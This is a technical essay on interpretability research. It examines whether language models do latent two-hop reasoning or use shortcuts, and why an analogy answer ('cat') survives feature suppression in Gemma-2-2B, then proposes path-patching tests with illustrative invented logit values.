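Gemma-2-2B, the model in the puppy experiment, also represents the middle fact on questions like this. For *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, researchers wrote 100 such questions, half with a US state as the middle fact and half with a country. They pruned each question's attribution graph to its 40 to 80 most influential nodes, then had a language model group the features by their descriptions. As mentioned earlier, this pipeline found a group for the middle fact in 97 of the 100 graphs.

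They then multiplied the activity of these groups by 0 or by 2. Zeroing them lowered the probability of the right answer and doubling them raised it, both on questions the model had answered correctly and on those it had got wrong. This intervention is gentler than the push of −80 in the analogy study, so the drop is better evidence that these features normally contribute to the answer.

The researchers do not report how many correct answers remained the model's top prediction, and an answer can lose probability and still rank first. The study therefore shows that the middle fact helps, but not how often the model could have answered correctly without it.

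Some questions also test the second step poorly. When a model is asked for the capital of the country containing Cancun, the middle fact is Mexico and the answer is Mexico City. A feature that promotes "Mexico" could therefore supply the start of the answer without the model looking up a capital.

Failing to find the middle fact is not good evidence of a shortcut, because the result may depend on the tool. On the question about Burlington, the pipeline found a group for Vermont among transcoder features, but not when the researchers used individual MLP neurons instead.

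*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes feature swaps in Gemma 2, using a Dallas graph with 1,182 features. The researchers could steer the features for the city, the state, the capital, or any combination to redirect the answer to another state's capital. No single choice worked for every pair of states, so they report the best combination for each pair. These successes are weaker evidence for a middle step than the swaps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, because steering the new capital's features can produce the new answer without any lookup.

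### How a model can learn to skip the middle fact

Training reinforces any association that helps a model predict the next token. If many texts mention Austin soon after Dallas, the model can learn to raise the score of "Austin" after "Dallas" without using Texas as an intermediate step.

*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) describes subject-object shortcuts, where a model relies on an association between the subject of the question and the answer. Its example asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is meant to find the year, 1984, first. But Johansson is American, so many texts mention her together with the United States, and a model can answer correctly without knowing when she was born. The paper also describes relation-object shortcuts,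 where the wording of the question is enough. For example, "United States" is a common continuation of "the country of", whoever the question is about.

Earlier work had mostly tested whether models recall the middle entity. For example, *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) introduced 45,595 pairs of one-step and two-step prompts and a measure of how strongly a model recalls the middle entity when a prompt mentions it only indirectly. This measure cannot show whether the model needed the middle entity to answer.

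Yang and colleagues checked how many questions in another earlier test set, Compositional Celebrities, could have a subject-object shortcut. They searched a large public collection of training text for documents containing both the subject and the answer of each question. They found at least one for 85% of all questions and for 100% of those about the capital of a celebrity's country. A single shared document is weak evidence of a shortcut, so these figures show where one could exist, not how often models use one.

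### Test sets that exclude shortcuts

Yang and colleagues then built a test set, SOCRATES, in which such shortcuts should be rare. They chose well-known facts whose combination seldom appears in text, and dropped subjects whose names reveal the middle fact, such as the University of Washington. Most companies don't publish their training data, so they used 4.8 billion documents from public collections as a stand-in. They dropped every question whose subject and answer appeared together in any of these documents, which left 7,232 questions.

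They tested 41 models and scored each one only on questions where it knew both separate facts. They also excluded questions that the model could answer without the subject, and answers in which it wrote out the middle step. The two best models scored as follows:

| Model | Middle fact is a country | Middle fact is a year | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.6% | 6.7% | 8.4% |
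| GPT-4o | 84.5% | 5.7% | 7.6% |

The overall scores are low mainly because of the mix of questions. The middle fact is a year in 6,975 of them and a country in only 166. The other 91 use a city or a university, which is too few to draw firm conclusions about those types. When GPT-4o could write out its reasoning, it answered 92.8% of the questions correctly, so it could combine the facts if it first stated the middle one. Yang and colleagues speculate that models do better with countries because they see facts about countries together, or already combined, more often in training.

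The researchers also made an unfiltered test set with almost the same mix of relations, and scores on it were about three times as high. Shortcuts are the most likely explanation, although filtering may also have removed questions that were easier for other reasons.

The clearest evidence of real two-step reasoning comes from OLMo-7B, because its developers published all its training data in order. Yang and colleagues found 110 questions where the model knew both facts at some point in training and was probably not guessing. The model answered 13 of the two-step questions correctly at some point, and for 12 of them it had learned the separate facts first. The subject and the answer never appeared in the same training sequence, so the model could not have learned to link them by seeing them together.

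The question about Dallas would almost certainly fail these filters, since many documents mention both Dallas and Austin. The high scores for countries make it plausible that models combine facts on similar questions, but a model could still answer this one from a memorized link between Dallas and Austin.

In *Bridge Routing Heads*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026) filtered questions by how the models behaved instead of by what their training data contained. They kept a question only if the model knew both facts and failed when either the subject or the first relation was removed from the prompt. Of the remaining English questions, Llama 3.1 70B answered 3,538 of 10,059 correctly (35%), and Qwen 2.5 72B answered 1,700 of 4,101 (41%). So even fairly large models often fail to combine two facts they know when they have to answer immediately.

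### Where each step happens

The layers of a transformer run in a fixed order, so researchers can ask at which layer the middle fact appears and at which layer the answer does. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) studied this in Gemma-3-4B-it, a 34-layer model related to the earlier Gemma-2-2B. It used two lenses, which translate the residual stream at one layer and position into a ranking of words. The simpler one applies the unembedding immediately, skipping the remaining layers. The other, the Jacobian lens, also accounts for how later layers usually transform the vector.

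The model correctly answered 25 of 46 questions about US cities and 30 of 51 about cities elsewhere. With the Jacobian lens, the right state was typically among the top five words at the city's position from layer 7, and the right country from layer 15. At the last position, the state (typically at layer 23) appeared before the capital (typically at layer 27) on 92% of the US questions, as it should if the model reasons in two steps. On 77% of the questions about other countries, the capital appeared at the same layer as the country or earlier, as it would if the model had memorised a link from city to capital.

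But the editing experiments do not support a pure shortcut for those countries. Zahedi and colleagues weakened the direction for one country at the city's position and added the direction for another. The model then named the new country's capital in 98% of pairs, and the same edit with US states worked in 92%. Editing the city's name worked in only 85% of pairs for countries and 65% for states, so the country or state at that position influenced the answer more than the city's name did. The added directions were strong, so a weaker shortcut could still have been present.

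Information about the city mattered at different positions in different layers. Zahedi and colleagues copied single vectors from a run about Oakland into the run about Dallas. Copying the vector at the city's position changed the answer at layers up to 24, and copying the one at the last position changed it at layer 25 and later.

The word "Texas" was also readable at the last position, but replacing it with "California" there made the model answer "California", not "Sacramento". Across all pairs, such edits produced the new capital at most 8% of the time for US states and 22% for countries. Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model works out the capital from the copy of the state at the city's position. A middle fact can therefore be readable at a position where the model does not use it for the next step.

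Kim and colleagues looked for the attention heads that carry the middle entity towards the answer by searching for heads that mattered when the model had to work out the middle entity, but not when the question supplied it. Of the 5,120 heads in each model, they found 70 in Llama and 42 in Qwen that mattered in every language they tested. Most of Llama's were in layers 14 to 38 of 80, while Qwen's were concentrated around layers 47 to 57.

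Replacing these heads' outputs with averages reduced the typical probability of the right answer to between 13% and 43% of its previous value, depending on the model and language. Replacing the same number of random heads from the same layers reduced it by at most about 5%. Like a direct route, these heads copy information across positions, but they copy a middle entity that the model has already computed.

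### How the timing causes failures

A transformer cannot return to an earlier layer at the same position. If it identifies Texas only after passing the layers that link states to capitals, it may be unable to retrieve the capital. This explanation comes from *Hopping Too Late* (2024), which used prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to get from the song to John Lennon, then to Yoko Ono. According to the hypothesis, models store most factual knowledge in early layers, so the layers that remain after the model identifies Lennon may lack the fact of who his spouse is.

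Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, point out that later layers also store knowledge and offer a more specific explanation. They gave Llama-2-7B 568 questions about chains of people, such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is". The model answered 52.3% correctly. In 42.4% of cases it stopped at the middle person, in this example Mozart's mother, Maria. In the other 5.3% it ignored the middle person and named, for example, Mozart's own spouse.

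At the word "mother", the model cannot access the words that follow, so its upper layers there prepare "Maria" as a possible next word, just as they would for "Mozart's mother is". When a later position copies information from those upper layers, it raises the score of "Maria" directly. By then the computation has passed the layers that could have used Maria to find her husband, Leopold, so the model wrongly outputs the middle fact instead of looking up the next one.

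Gemma-3-4B-it makes the same kind of mistake. Zahedi and colleagues found that most of its wrong answers answered only the first step of the question, such as "Florida" for the capital of the state containing Tampa.

Yu and colleagues tested their explanation by changing the architecture. Their "back attention" lets lower layers read vectors from higher layers at other positions, so the model can still use a middle fact that appears only in a late layer. With this change, a one-layer transformer matched a two-layer one on arithmetic tasks, and five existing language models became more accurate on five reasoning datasets.

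*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) proposes a different cause. A model learns to produce "Hay" as an output when it learns that Russ's spouse is Hay, but it learns to use "Hay" as an input when it learns where Hay was born. A vector that helps the model output a name may be poorly suited to looking up a fact about that person.

A measurement by Zahedi and colleagues fits this idea. They compared the direction that makes the model output a word with the direction that later layers usually turn into that word. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.06 at layer 8 and 0.31 at layer 20. The measurement does not show that the mismatch causes failures, because they did not vary how the model learned its facts.

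Some failures also come from weak or misdirected copying between positions. Kim and colleagues took questions that a model answered correctly in English but not in another language, and doubled the outputs of the heads that carry the middle entity. This corrected 37% to 52% of the errors in Llama and 12% to 35% in Qwen, so the models already had the knowledge they needed for those answers. Doubling the outputs of the same number of random heads corrected about 10% in Llama and 5% in Qwen.

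### Why a skipped fact is not a direct route

A model that has stored a link between Dallas and Austin can skip Texas, but its route is usually still indirect because it passes through at least one MLP. Researchers generally find that MLPs store associations between facts while attention moves information between positions. In Llama-2-7B, for example, Yu and colleagues found that MLP neurons at an entity's position add information about the entity before attention extracts it.

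In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the shortcut runs from features for Dallas to features that promote "Austin", all of which represent parts of MLP outputs. Although it skips a reasoning step, the path from the embedding of "Dallas" to the logit still has three edges in the graph, because it passes through a Dallas feature and then a "say Austin" feature.

Attention heads can also store associations. For example, one GPT-2 head links "documentaries" to "films". A head that turned "Dallas" into "Austin" would provide a direct route, but it would do so whatever the question. An MLP can respond to "Dallas" and "capital" together, so it is better suited to storing an answer that depends on the question.

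The length of the path and the number of reasoning hops can therefore vary independently. If a short path has one or two edges from embedding to logit and a long path has more, there are four combinations:

| Graph path | One reasoning hop: Dallas to Austin | Two reasoning hops: Dallas to Texas to Austin |
|---|---|---|
| Short | An attention head turns "Dallas" into "Austin" (1 edge) | A Texas feature responds to the embedding of "Dallas" and raises the "Austin" logit (2 edges) |
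| Long | Dallas features activate "say Austin" features (3 edges) | Dallas features activate Texas features, which activate "say Austin" features (4 edges) |

Lindsey and colleagues found both long paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The short paths for Dallas are hypothetical, but similar ones exist for simpler tasks. In arithmetic prompts, for example, first-layer features for the equals sign sometimes directly promote simple numbers in the output. That path has only two edges, but it passes through an MLP.

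Only the attention head in the table provides a direct route. A direct route could in principle contain both reasoning hops, if one head turned "Dallas" into "Texas" and a later head turned "Texas" into "Austin". An attribution graph would include this chain in its direct edge, with no node for Texas.

The same distinction applies to the puppy prompt. If an early MLP stores the link between "kitten" and "cat", the model could skip the analogy without using a direct route.

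## Other reasons an answer survives when its backbone is suppressed

Alagbe and colleagues suppressed four transcoder features and left the rest of the model alone, so many other things could have kept working, including a link between "kitten" and "cat" in an early MLP. Even without a direct route, "cat" might have survived because they missed features that mattered, because the suppression disturbed this prompt less than the others, because later parts of the model compensated, or because "cat" was a likely word in any case.

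### Features outside the backbone

The ten traced paths are a small sample of a graph with tens of thousands of edges, and they can easily miss features that work in parallel. Suppose, for example, that one feature adds 3 to the "cat" logit and eight others add 1 each. Five backward walks, each starting with a different edge, would find the strong feature and four of the weak ones. Suppressing those five would remove 7 of the total 11 and leave 4, which might be enough for the model to still answer "cat".

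Birardi and Paulo (2026) measured how much such selections leave out in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*. On a Gemma-2-2B graph for the question about Dallas, 21 hand-picked features carried 30% of the influence from the input tokens to the output, and 458 automatically selected features carried 53%. These figures come from a cross-layer transcoder and a factual question, so they do not transfer exactly, but a selection of four features probably leaves out most of the influence too.

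Influence in the graph is also a poor guide to which features control the answer. Birardi and Paulo took questions about cities in the 49 states other than Texas, suppressed the features for the original state and amplified features from the Dallas graph, to test whether the model would answer "Austin". Amplifying hand-picked features worked for 38 states, with an average of only four amplified per run. Amplifying the 21 features with the most influence worked for 3 states, and amplifying the top 100 worked for 6. The comparison somewhat favours the hand-picked features, because the researchers tried seven combinations of them for each state and only one set of the most influential ones. Still, four features can be enough to control an answer, though following the strongest edges may not find the right four.

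A backbone contains only transcoder features, so suppressing it also left error nodes and attention heads untouched. If the transcoder captures the step from "kitten" to "cat" badly, most of that step is in the error nodes, and the model still computes it when the features are suppressed. Attention heads also kept copying information from the "kitten" position, including information that earlier MLPs had added there.

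The removal was therefore almost certainly incomplete, but it was almost as incomplete on the other prompts. Their backbones also made up only about 1% of the graph, yet their answers collapsed. For "cat", the remaining 99% must have been more useful, or the suppression less damaging.

### Four features against nine or ten

The suppression probably did less damage on the puppy prompt than on the others. Each suppressed feature moves the activations by 80 along its own vector. If the vectors are at right angles to one another, n pushes combine to a length of 80√n, which is 160 for four features, 240 for nine and about 253 for ten. If they all point the same way, the lengths are 320, 720 and 800. These figures are only a rough guide, because the features sit in different layers and the layers in between react to each push, but the puppy prompt was pushed perhaps half to two thirds as hard as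 the others.

A smaller set of suppressed features is also less likely to include a critical one. On the Berlin prompt, one of the nine features broke the answer by itself. If Alagbe and colleagues had suppressed four of the nine at random, they would have missed that feature 56% of the time. The same calculation gives 28% for the Cairo prompt, 17% for the Tokyo and teacher prompts, 7% for the Rome prompt and zero for the bird prompt. Four features that didn't include a critical one might still have broken the answer together, so these percentages are upper limits on how often it would have survived. Even so, one survival among prompts with only four suppressed features would not be surprising.

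Where the features are seems to matter as much as how many there are. On the five main prompts, suppressing a single feature in layer 25, the last layer, changed the answer in 9 of 12 tests. In all earlier layers together it did so in 10 of 37. Without the fragile bird prompt, the counts are 7 of 10 and 4 of 29. Hardly anything follows layer 25 except the final normalisation and the unembedding, so a push there goes almost straight into the logits. It changes the raw logit of each token v by roughly

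−80 × u(v) · d / s

whether or not the feature had anything to do with the answer. If none of the four puppy features was in layer 25, that alone could explain why "cat" survived.

The control runs cannot settle this because the controls differed from the backbones in depth as well as number. All 12 of the listed control features are in layers 3 to 13, while nearly all the backbone features are in layers 16 to 25. The closest thing to a large control set is a run in which Alagbe and colleagues suppressed nine template and analogy features together. The model then answered all five main prompts with a colon. They suggest that it defaulted to list punctuation once it could detect neither the template nor the analogy, but the same answer to five different prompts could equally be a sign of general damage.

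Birardi and Paulo show how misleading a missing answer can be. They ran swaps like the one with Dallas on four kinds of question, then repeated each swap with random features, matching the number in every layer and avoiding all the features they had linked to the task. The results at their standard settings were:

| Questions about | Old answer disappeared: chosen features | Old answer disappeared: random features | New answer appeared: chosen features | New answer appeared: random features |
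|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 92.8% | 83.4% | 31.4% | 4.6% |
| Books | 64.4% | 88.1% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Products | 64.4% | 87.4% | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Paintings | 37.8% | 74.4% | 4.4% | 0.0% |

In three of the four groups, intervening on random features removed the old answer more often than intervening on the chosen ones. Choosing the right features mattered only for producing a particular new answer. So a change from "Germany" to "France" is better evidence of what the suppressed features did than a change to "1111" or a row of "of", which is weak evidence.

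However, these interventions were much larger than those in the analogy study. In the ten swaps for which Birardi and Paulo give counts, they changed between 130 and 282 features and multiplied the amplified ones by 20. Ten random features pushed down by 80 might do much less harm. The garbled text, at least, often came from amplifying features too strongly. When a swap was meant to produce the capital of Oklahoma, the output tended to begin with "AddTagHelper", a fragment of code. In one group of 42 failed swaps, keeping the same features but reducing the amplification from 20 to 5 produced the right capital in 37.

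Results for attention heads are equally mixed. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, removed heads from three models with about 1 billion active parameters and compared each result with the effect of removing ten random sets of equal size from the same layers. In OLMo 1B, removing five chosen heads in layer 0 lowered accuracy on continuing sequences such as the days of the week by 80.5 percentage points. Removing five random heads from that layer lowered it by 57.5 points on average. In Pythia 1B, removing five chosen heads lowered accuracy by 69 points on a task about choosing a later year, while removing random sets from the same layers did not lower it. A matched control is therefore needed in each case, because it can account for most of an effect or none of it.

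Differences in force explain both the six failures and the one survival without assuming anything special about kittens. But suppressing a single feature was enough to break the answer on each of the other prompts, so total force cannot be the only factor. The location of the features or the strength of the competing words must also matter.

### Self-repair

When researchers remove part of a model, later parts sometimes compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. Often a later attention layer then contributed more to the original answer. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the leading token's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two changes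 together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

The top answer can stay the same even if later layers repair only 70% of a loss. "Cat" led all other tokens combined by 1.1 on the logit scale. If later layers had restored 70% of what the four features contributed to that lead, suppressing the features could have initially removed up to 1.1 / 0.3, or about 3.7, and "cat" would still have ranked first. The 70% figure was measured for whole attention layers in a different model, so this calculation shows only that partial repair could be enough.

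Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the finding to single attention heads and ordinary text. They compared how much a head adds directly to the right token's logit with how much that logit falls when they replace the head's output. If a head adds 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the model has repaired 0.3. Repair occurred in several model families, but it was erratic. For the same head, it could be almost absent on one token and exceed the head's direct contribution on another.

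Possibly 30% of the repair came from the final normalisation, which involves no backup component at all. Removing a head usually shortens the final vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If r is the old normalising factor divided by the new one, then

change in logit = (r − 1) × old logit + r × change in direct effect

If the old logit is 15, the lost direct effect is 0.5 and r = 1.02, rescaling makes the logit fall by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rescaling is a poor explanation for the puppy prompt because it cannot change which token ranks first. A push of −80 may also lengthen the vector instead of shortening it.

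*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a related process that occurs even in an intact model. In five of seven model families, including Gemma, each layer tends to write a vector that partly reverses what the layer before it wrote. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2. Changing the strength of one layer's contribution also changes how strongly the next layer opposes it. If a suppressed feature's output would have been partly cancelled anyway, suppressing the feature has less effect than its own contribution suggests. But this correction is strongest in the first two thirds of a model's layers, and the known backbones in the analogy study lie almost entirely in the last third or so.

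#### Finding the backups

A backup component is hard to find because it may do very little until something else fails. In July 2026, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, introduced a way to search for such components. The user first chooses a primary set, the parts whose removal the model seems to survive. For every other component, the method then measures two effects on the logits: the effect of removing it from the intact model, and the effect of removing it after the primary set has gone. Its score is

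size of the effect without the primary set − size of the effect with the primary set present

A backup that was idle before gets a high score. A component that is irrelevant, or that matters equally in both conditions, scores about zero. Effect size is measured over the whole output distribution, with more weight on tokens that were likely in the original run, so the user does not need to specify a correct answer. Scoring takes about two runs per component over a set of prompts. For the 208 attention heads of Gemma-2-2B, this took 35 seconds on one graphics processor.

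Gong and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small, on the task of choosing between two names. Earlier researchers had identified three heads that write the right name to the output, along with eight backup heads. Removing the three main heads lowered the right name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The new score ranked a known backup above another head 94.1% of the time. The best score based only on the intact model reached 66.5%, and the same measure taken only after the removal reached 75.8%.

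They also checked that the method detected a response to these particular heads. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they selected the 16 sets most similar to the main heads in depth, damage to the task and overall effect on the output. When they used these sets in place of the main heads, the figure fell to about 40%, slightly worse than chance. In another test, they removed the main heads and held the eight top-scoring heads at their original outputs so they could not respond. The right name's lead fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they held eight random heads instead.

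The evidence beyond this task is weaker. The scores agreed with a separate measurement of repair in 11 of 12 further cases, but the average rank agreement was only 0.123. On eight other models, the heads the method chose completed a known circuit better than random heads did.

This evidence for self-repair concerns attention heads or whole layers. McGrath and colleagues left open whether models also compensate for missing features, and the later work on heads does not answer that. Self-repair also needs later layers, and few remain after the puppy features if those are as late as the features in the main backbones. A self-repair explanation would also have to account for why none of the other six prompts recovered, even though several of their answers started with a much larger lead.

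Self-repair and a direct route could both be involved. The backup might be an attention head that turns "kitten" into "cat" but contributes little while the features are working. After suppression, the answer would arrive by a direct route, even though the model normally produces it through features. The survival of "cat" would then show what the model can do when those features are suppressed, but it would be poor evidence of what the model did on the original prompt.

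### "Cat" as a likely word in any case

A text that mentions puppies, dogs and kittens is likely to mention cats. The model might favour "cat" because of the topic alone, in which case the analogy features would only strengthen that preference. The main difference from the co-occurrence shortcuts in two-step questions is that no single word needs to point to the answer, because "puppy", "dog" and "kitten" could each contribute a little.

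Xu found that components can change the size of the top token's lead without changing which token comes first. In OLMoE, one of the three models, removing a group of heads cut the right name's lead over the wrong one from 3.95 to 0.95, but the right name still came first about as often as before. A test that records only the model's words, like the one on the puppy prompt, would have missed this loss.

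The other analogies offer some indirect support. When Alagbe and colleagues suppressed one layer-4 template feature, the answer "school" changed to "classroom" and "air" changed to "sky", while the capital prompts were unaffected. Both new answers were also associated with the cue word. No other word associated with "kitten" fits as well as "cat", so the same kind of disturbance might occur there without changing the answer.

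But "Germany" and the other capital answers did not survive full suppression, despite their strong associations. The topic explanation therefore works best combined with the weaker push, which may have disturbed the model enough for it to lose the analogy but not the subject. Alagbe and colleagues do not report how likely "cat" is after the same words in a non-analogy sentence, so the strength of this preference is unknown.

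We also can't infer the path from a preference based on topic, because it could come from features for pets or from attention heads that carry the three animal words straight to the logits. In the second case, the model would favor "cat" because of direct routes from several words, and "kitten" might not be the most important of them.

### What a backbone of four features indicates

Supporters of the direct-route explanation have a good reply to the objection that suppression was not equally strong in every case. A walk that goes straight between the "cat" logit and the "kitten" embedding, in either direction, collects no features, so the direct route itself could explain the low feature count.

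Several other kinds of path would also keep the count low:

| Path that the backward walk follows | New features in the backbone | Direct route? | Did the suppression target it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" logit ← embedding of "kitten" | 0 | Yes | No |
| "cat" logit ← error node | 0 | No | No |
| "cat" logit ← one pet feature ← embedding of "kitten" | 1 | No | Yes |
| "cat" logit ← features already found on another path | 0 | No | Yes |

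Error nodes pose the biggest problem for the direct-route explanation. They have no incoming edges, so a backward walk stops at them as it does at an embedding, and the published procedure doesn't exclude them from the walks. Walks that stop at error nodes produce the same small backbone and surviving answer as a direct route, but the answer comes from an MLP rather than directly from an embedding. Some prompts may be more prone to this. Birardi and Paulo suspect that a high rate of error nodes distorted one of their measurements on questions about paintings.

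The forward walks are slight evidence against error nodes being the full explanation. A walk that starts at an embedding cannot enter an error node, so the five forward walks should have collected features from any long route that the backward walks missed. The total was only four features, so the forward walks must have been short or shared most of their features.

However, walks on the main prompts also seem to have been short, since their backbones contain almost no early features. On the Berlin prompt, Alagbe and colleagues describe a layer-21 feature as the entry to the strongest path. Unless the walks had an unstated length limit, those on prompts whose answers did collapse must have jumped between an embedding and a late feature, or ended in an error node. So reaching an embedding or an error node after a few steps was not unusual in this study. A walk from the "cat" logit to "kitten"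 with no feature in between would set the puppy prompt apart, but a count of four cannot show whether any of the ten walks took that route.

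## How to test whether a direct route explains an answer

Anyone with the weights of Gemma-2-2B could find out whether "cat" came directly from "kitten". The six steps below combine methods published for other tasks. The sequence is a proposal, and no published study appears to have run it on the puppy prompt. All logit values for that prompt are invented to show how to read the results.

The first step is to run "Puppy is to dog as kitten is to" and check that the model answers "cat". The words "kitten", "cat" and "dog" should each be a single token. If the probability of "cat" is close to 0.756, the prompt probably matches the wording Alagbe and colleagues used.

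### Step 1: Measure the direct edge

A direct route helps the answer only if it raises "cat" relative to its rivals, so the thing to measure is a difference between two logits. Cat minus dog shows whether the model prefers the right answer to the one from the first pair. Cat minus kitten shows whether it does more than copy the cue word. The circuit-tracer library can build a graph for such a difference, according to Hanna and colleagues, so "kitten" does not have to be among the most likely next tokens. The edge from the embedding of "kitten" to cat minus dog is

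edge = (u(cat) − u(dog)) · J e(kitten)

where J again combines every path that passes through no MLP.

The signs of the two edges give some evidence about the mechanism. In the earlier example of a copying head, the route added 0.60 to "kitten", 0.42 to "cat" and 0.30 to "dog", so its edge is +0.12 for cat minus dog but −0.18 for cat minus kitten. A head that turned "kitten" into "cat" would make both edges positive.

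To find the route's share of the total, use the graph before pruning and add up the edges from each kind of source. Suppose "cat" leads "dog" by 3.0:

| Source | Contribution to cat minus dog |
|---|---|
| Embedding of "kitten" | +1.2 |
| Embeddings of other words | +0.3 |
| Transcoder features | +1.9 |
| Error nodes | −0.4 |
| Total | 3.0 |

The direct edge from "kitten" is 40% of the lead. Positive and negative contributions partly cancel, so a share can be misleading and can even exceed 100%, and it is safer to report the amounts as well. It also helps to compute the contribution of each of the 208 heads separately, because large effects in opposite directions can add up to a small total.

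A large edge justifies further testing, but it doesn't show that the direct route explains the answer. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested whether a model can report that researchers have steered its activations towards some concept. Removing the 200 transcoder features that directly raised the "Yes" logit the most had no measurable effect on the detection rate. But removing fewer than 200 features that directly lowered the "Yes" logit, which a ranking by direct contribution would have put at the bottom, cut the rate from 39.5% to 10.1%.

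### Step 2: Change the embedding on the direct route alone

The next step is to replace "kitten" with another animal, but only on the paths that avoid the MLPs.

*Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of models that recover formulas from data, replaced a token's activations with those of the token closest in meaning, which keeps them realistic. For "kitten", that might be "kittens" or "kitty", but either could raise the logit for "cat" just as much, making the swap seem to have no effect. "Lamb", "foal" and "calf" are better replacements because they also name young animals, but of other species. Averaging over several of them reduces the influence of any one word.

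With "lamb", the procedure is:

1. Run the kitten prompt and record every MLP output, attention pattern and normalising factor.
2. Replace the embedding of "kitten" with the embedding of "lamb".
3. Run the model again, but overwrite the MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalising factors with the recorded values.

Any change in the logits must now have come through the direct route. Everything that can still vary is linear, so the change has to equal the difference between two edges. If the edge from "lamb" is 0.1 and the edge from "kitten" is 1.2, the lead of "cat" falls by 1.1, from 3.0 to 1.9. This run therefore mainly checks the calculation in step 1. It becomes more informative next to runs in which the MLPs and attention also change:

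| Embedding on the direct route | Source of MLP outputs and attention patterns | Cat minus dog |
|---|---|---|
| kitten | kitten prompt | 3.0 |
| lamb | kitten prompt | 1.9 |
| kitten | lamb prompt | 0.0 |
| lamb | lamb prompt | −1.5 |

For simplicity, the table leaves out changes in normalisation. The total effect, the change when "lamb" replaces "kitten" everywhere, is 4.5. The direct effect, the change when only the direct route carries "lamb", is 1.1. The indirect effect, the change when everything except the direct route comes from the lamb prompt, is 3.0.

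The direct and indirect effects add up to 4.1, not 4.5. The remaining 0.4 is an interaction, an effect that appears only when the embedding and the attention weight both change. Interactions are expected here because a head multiplies the two, so the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other.

The last row also tests the code, because a run that combines the embedding, MLP outputs and attention patterns of the lamb prompt must give exactly the same logits as an ordinary run on that prompt. *Whose Effect Is It?* proves more generally that replacing the model's whole state at points that every path must cross reproduces the total effect exactly.

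Two further measurements help identify the route. The first repeats the swap but also takes the layer-0 MLP's output at the "kitten" position from the lamb prompt. Any additional drop comes from the extended embedding. The second is the "cat" logit minus the "kitten" logit. If the route mainly copies the input token, removing "kitten" from it lowers the "kitten" logit most, so the "cat" logit falls relative to "dog" but rises relative to "kitten".

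### How path patching works

The swap in step 2 is a case of path patching, which feeds one input to some of a model's paths and a different input to the rest. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, explain the idea with a small network. It has two layers, f₀ and f₁, and each adds its output to its input:

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

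The input x appears four times, once for each path through the network. Each copy can therefore have its own value:

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

If x₀ is "lamb" and the other three copies are "kitten", only the path that skips both layers carries the new word. Applying the same principle to Gemma-2-2B means using "lamb" for every copy whose path avoids the MLPs and "kitten" for all the others.

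Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Interpretability in the Wild*, the original study of how GPT-2 small chooses between two names. On the study's prompts, the logit of the right name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the wrong one. The researchers replaced each attention head's output with its output on a similar prompt with three random names, but only along the paths from that head to the logits. This greatly reduced the right name's lead for three heads in layers 9 and 10 and increased it for two others. The paths avoided other attention heads but could pass through MLPs, so a "direct effect" in this study is broader than the effect of a direct route.

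Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues ran a test closer to the question about "kitten". They studied induction heads in a two-layer model without MLPs and asked how much of what these heads copy comes straight from the embedding of the copied token. On their scale, 0% means an explanation is as inaccurate as assuming that the induction heads do not matter, and 100% means it gives the same prediction error as the full model on every token. The embedding alone explained 64.1%, so even in this small model it left out a substantial part of what the heads used. Adding the paths from that token through first-layer heads raised the score to 86.2%.

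Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied a larger model, Pythia 2.8B, with prompts that asked for the sports of 1,500 athletes. They used path patching to find the heads that directly raised the correct sport's logit, and then to trace what those heads read from the athlete's name. The most important head relied largely on earlier MLP outputs at the last token of the name, so the route from the name to the answer was not direct, even though this head's weights and the unembedding were enough to classify the sport with 98% accuracy. The same two-stage test on "kitten" would show whether the heads that promote "cat" read the embedding itself or something an MLP added to it.

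Some versions of path patching cannot show whether a direct route explains an answer. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) measured one head's influence on another without holding the components between them fixed. The paper notes that the resulting score includes paths through those components, so it does not establish direct communication. For "kitten", a similar measurement would combine the effects of direct routes and routes through MLPs.

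### Step 3: Cross the two removals

Alagbe and colleagues switched the backbone off and left the direct route on. To interpret their result, a researcher also needs results with the direct route off, both with the backbone on and with it off.

We can turn the backbone off by setting its four features to their values on the lamb prompt and letting everything after them recompute. This removes what is specific to "kitten" and is gentler than a push of −80. We then record the MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalising factors of this new run. To turn off the direct route as well, we hold these values fixed and swap in the embedding of "lamb" as in step 2.

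Suppose the four runs give these values for cat minus dog:

| | Direct route on | Direct route off |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone on | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Backbone off | 2.2 | −0.5 |

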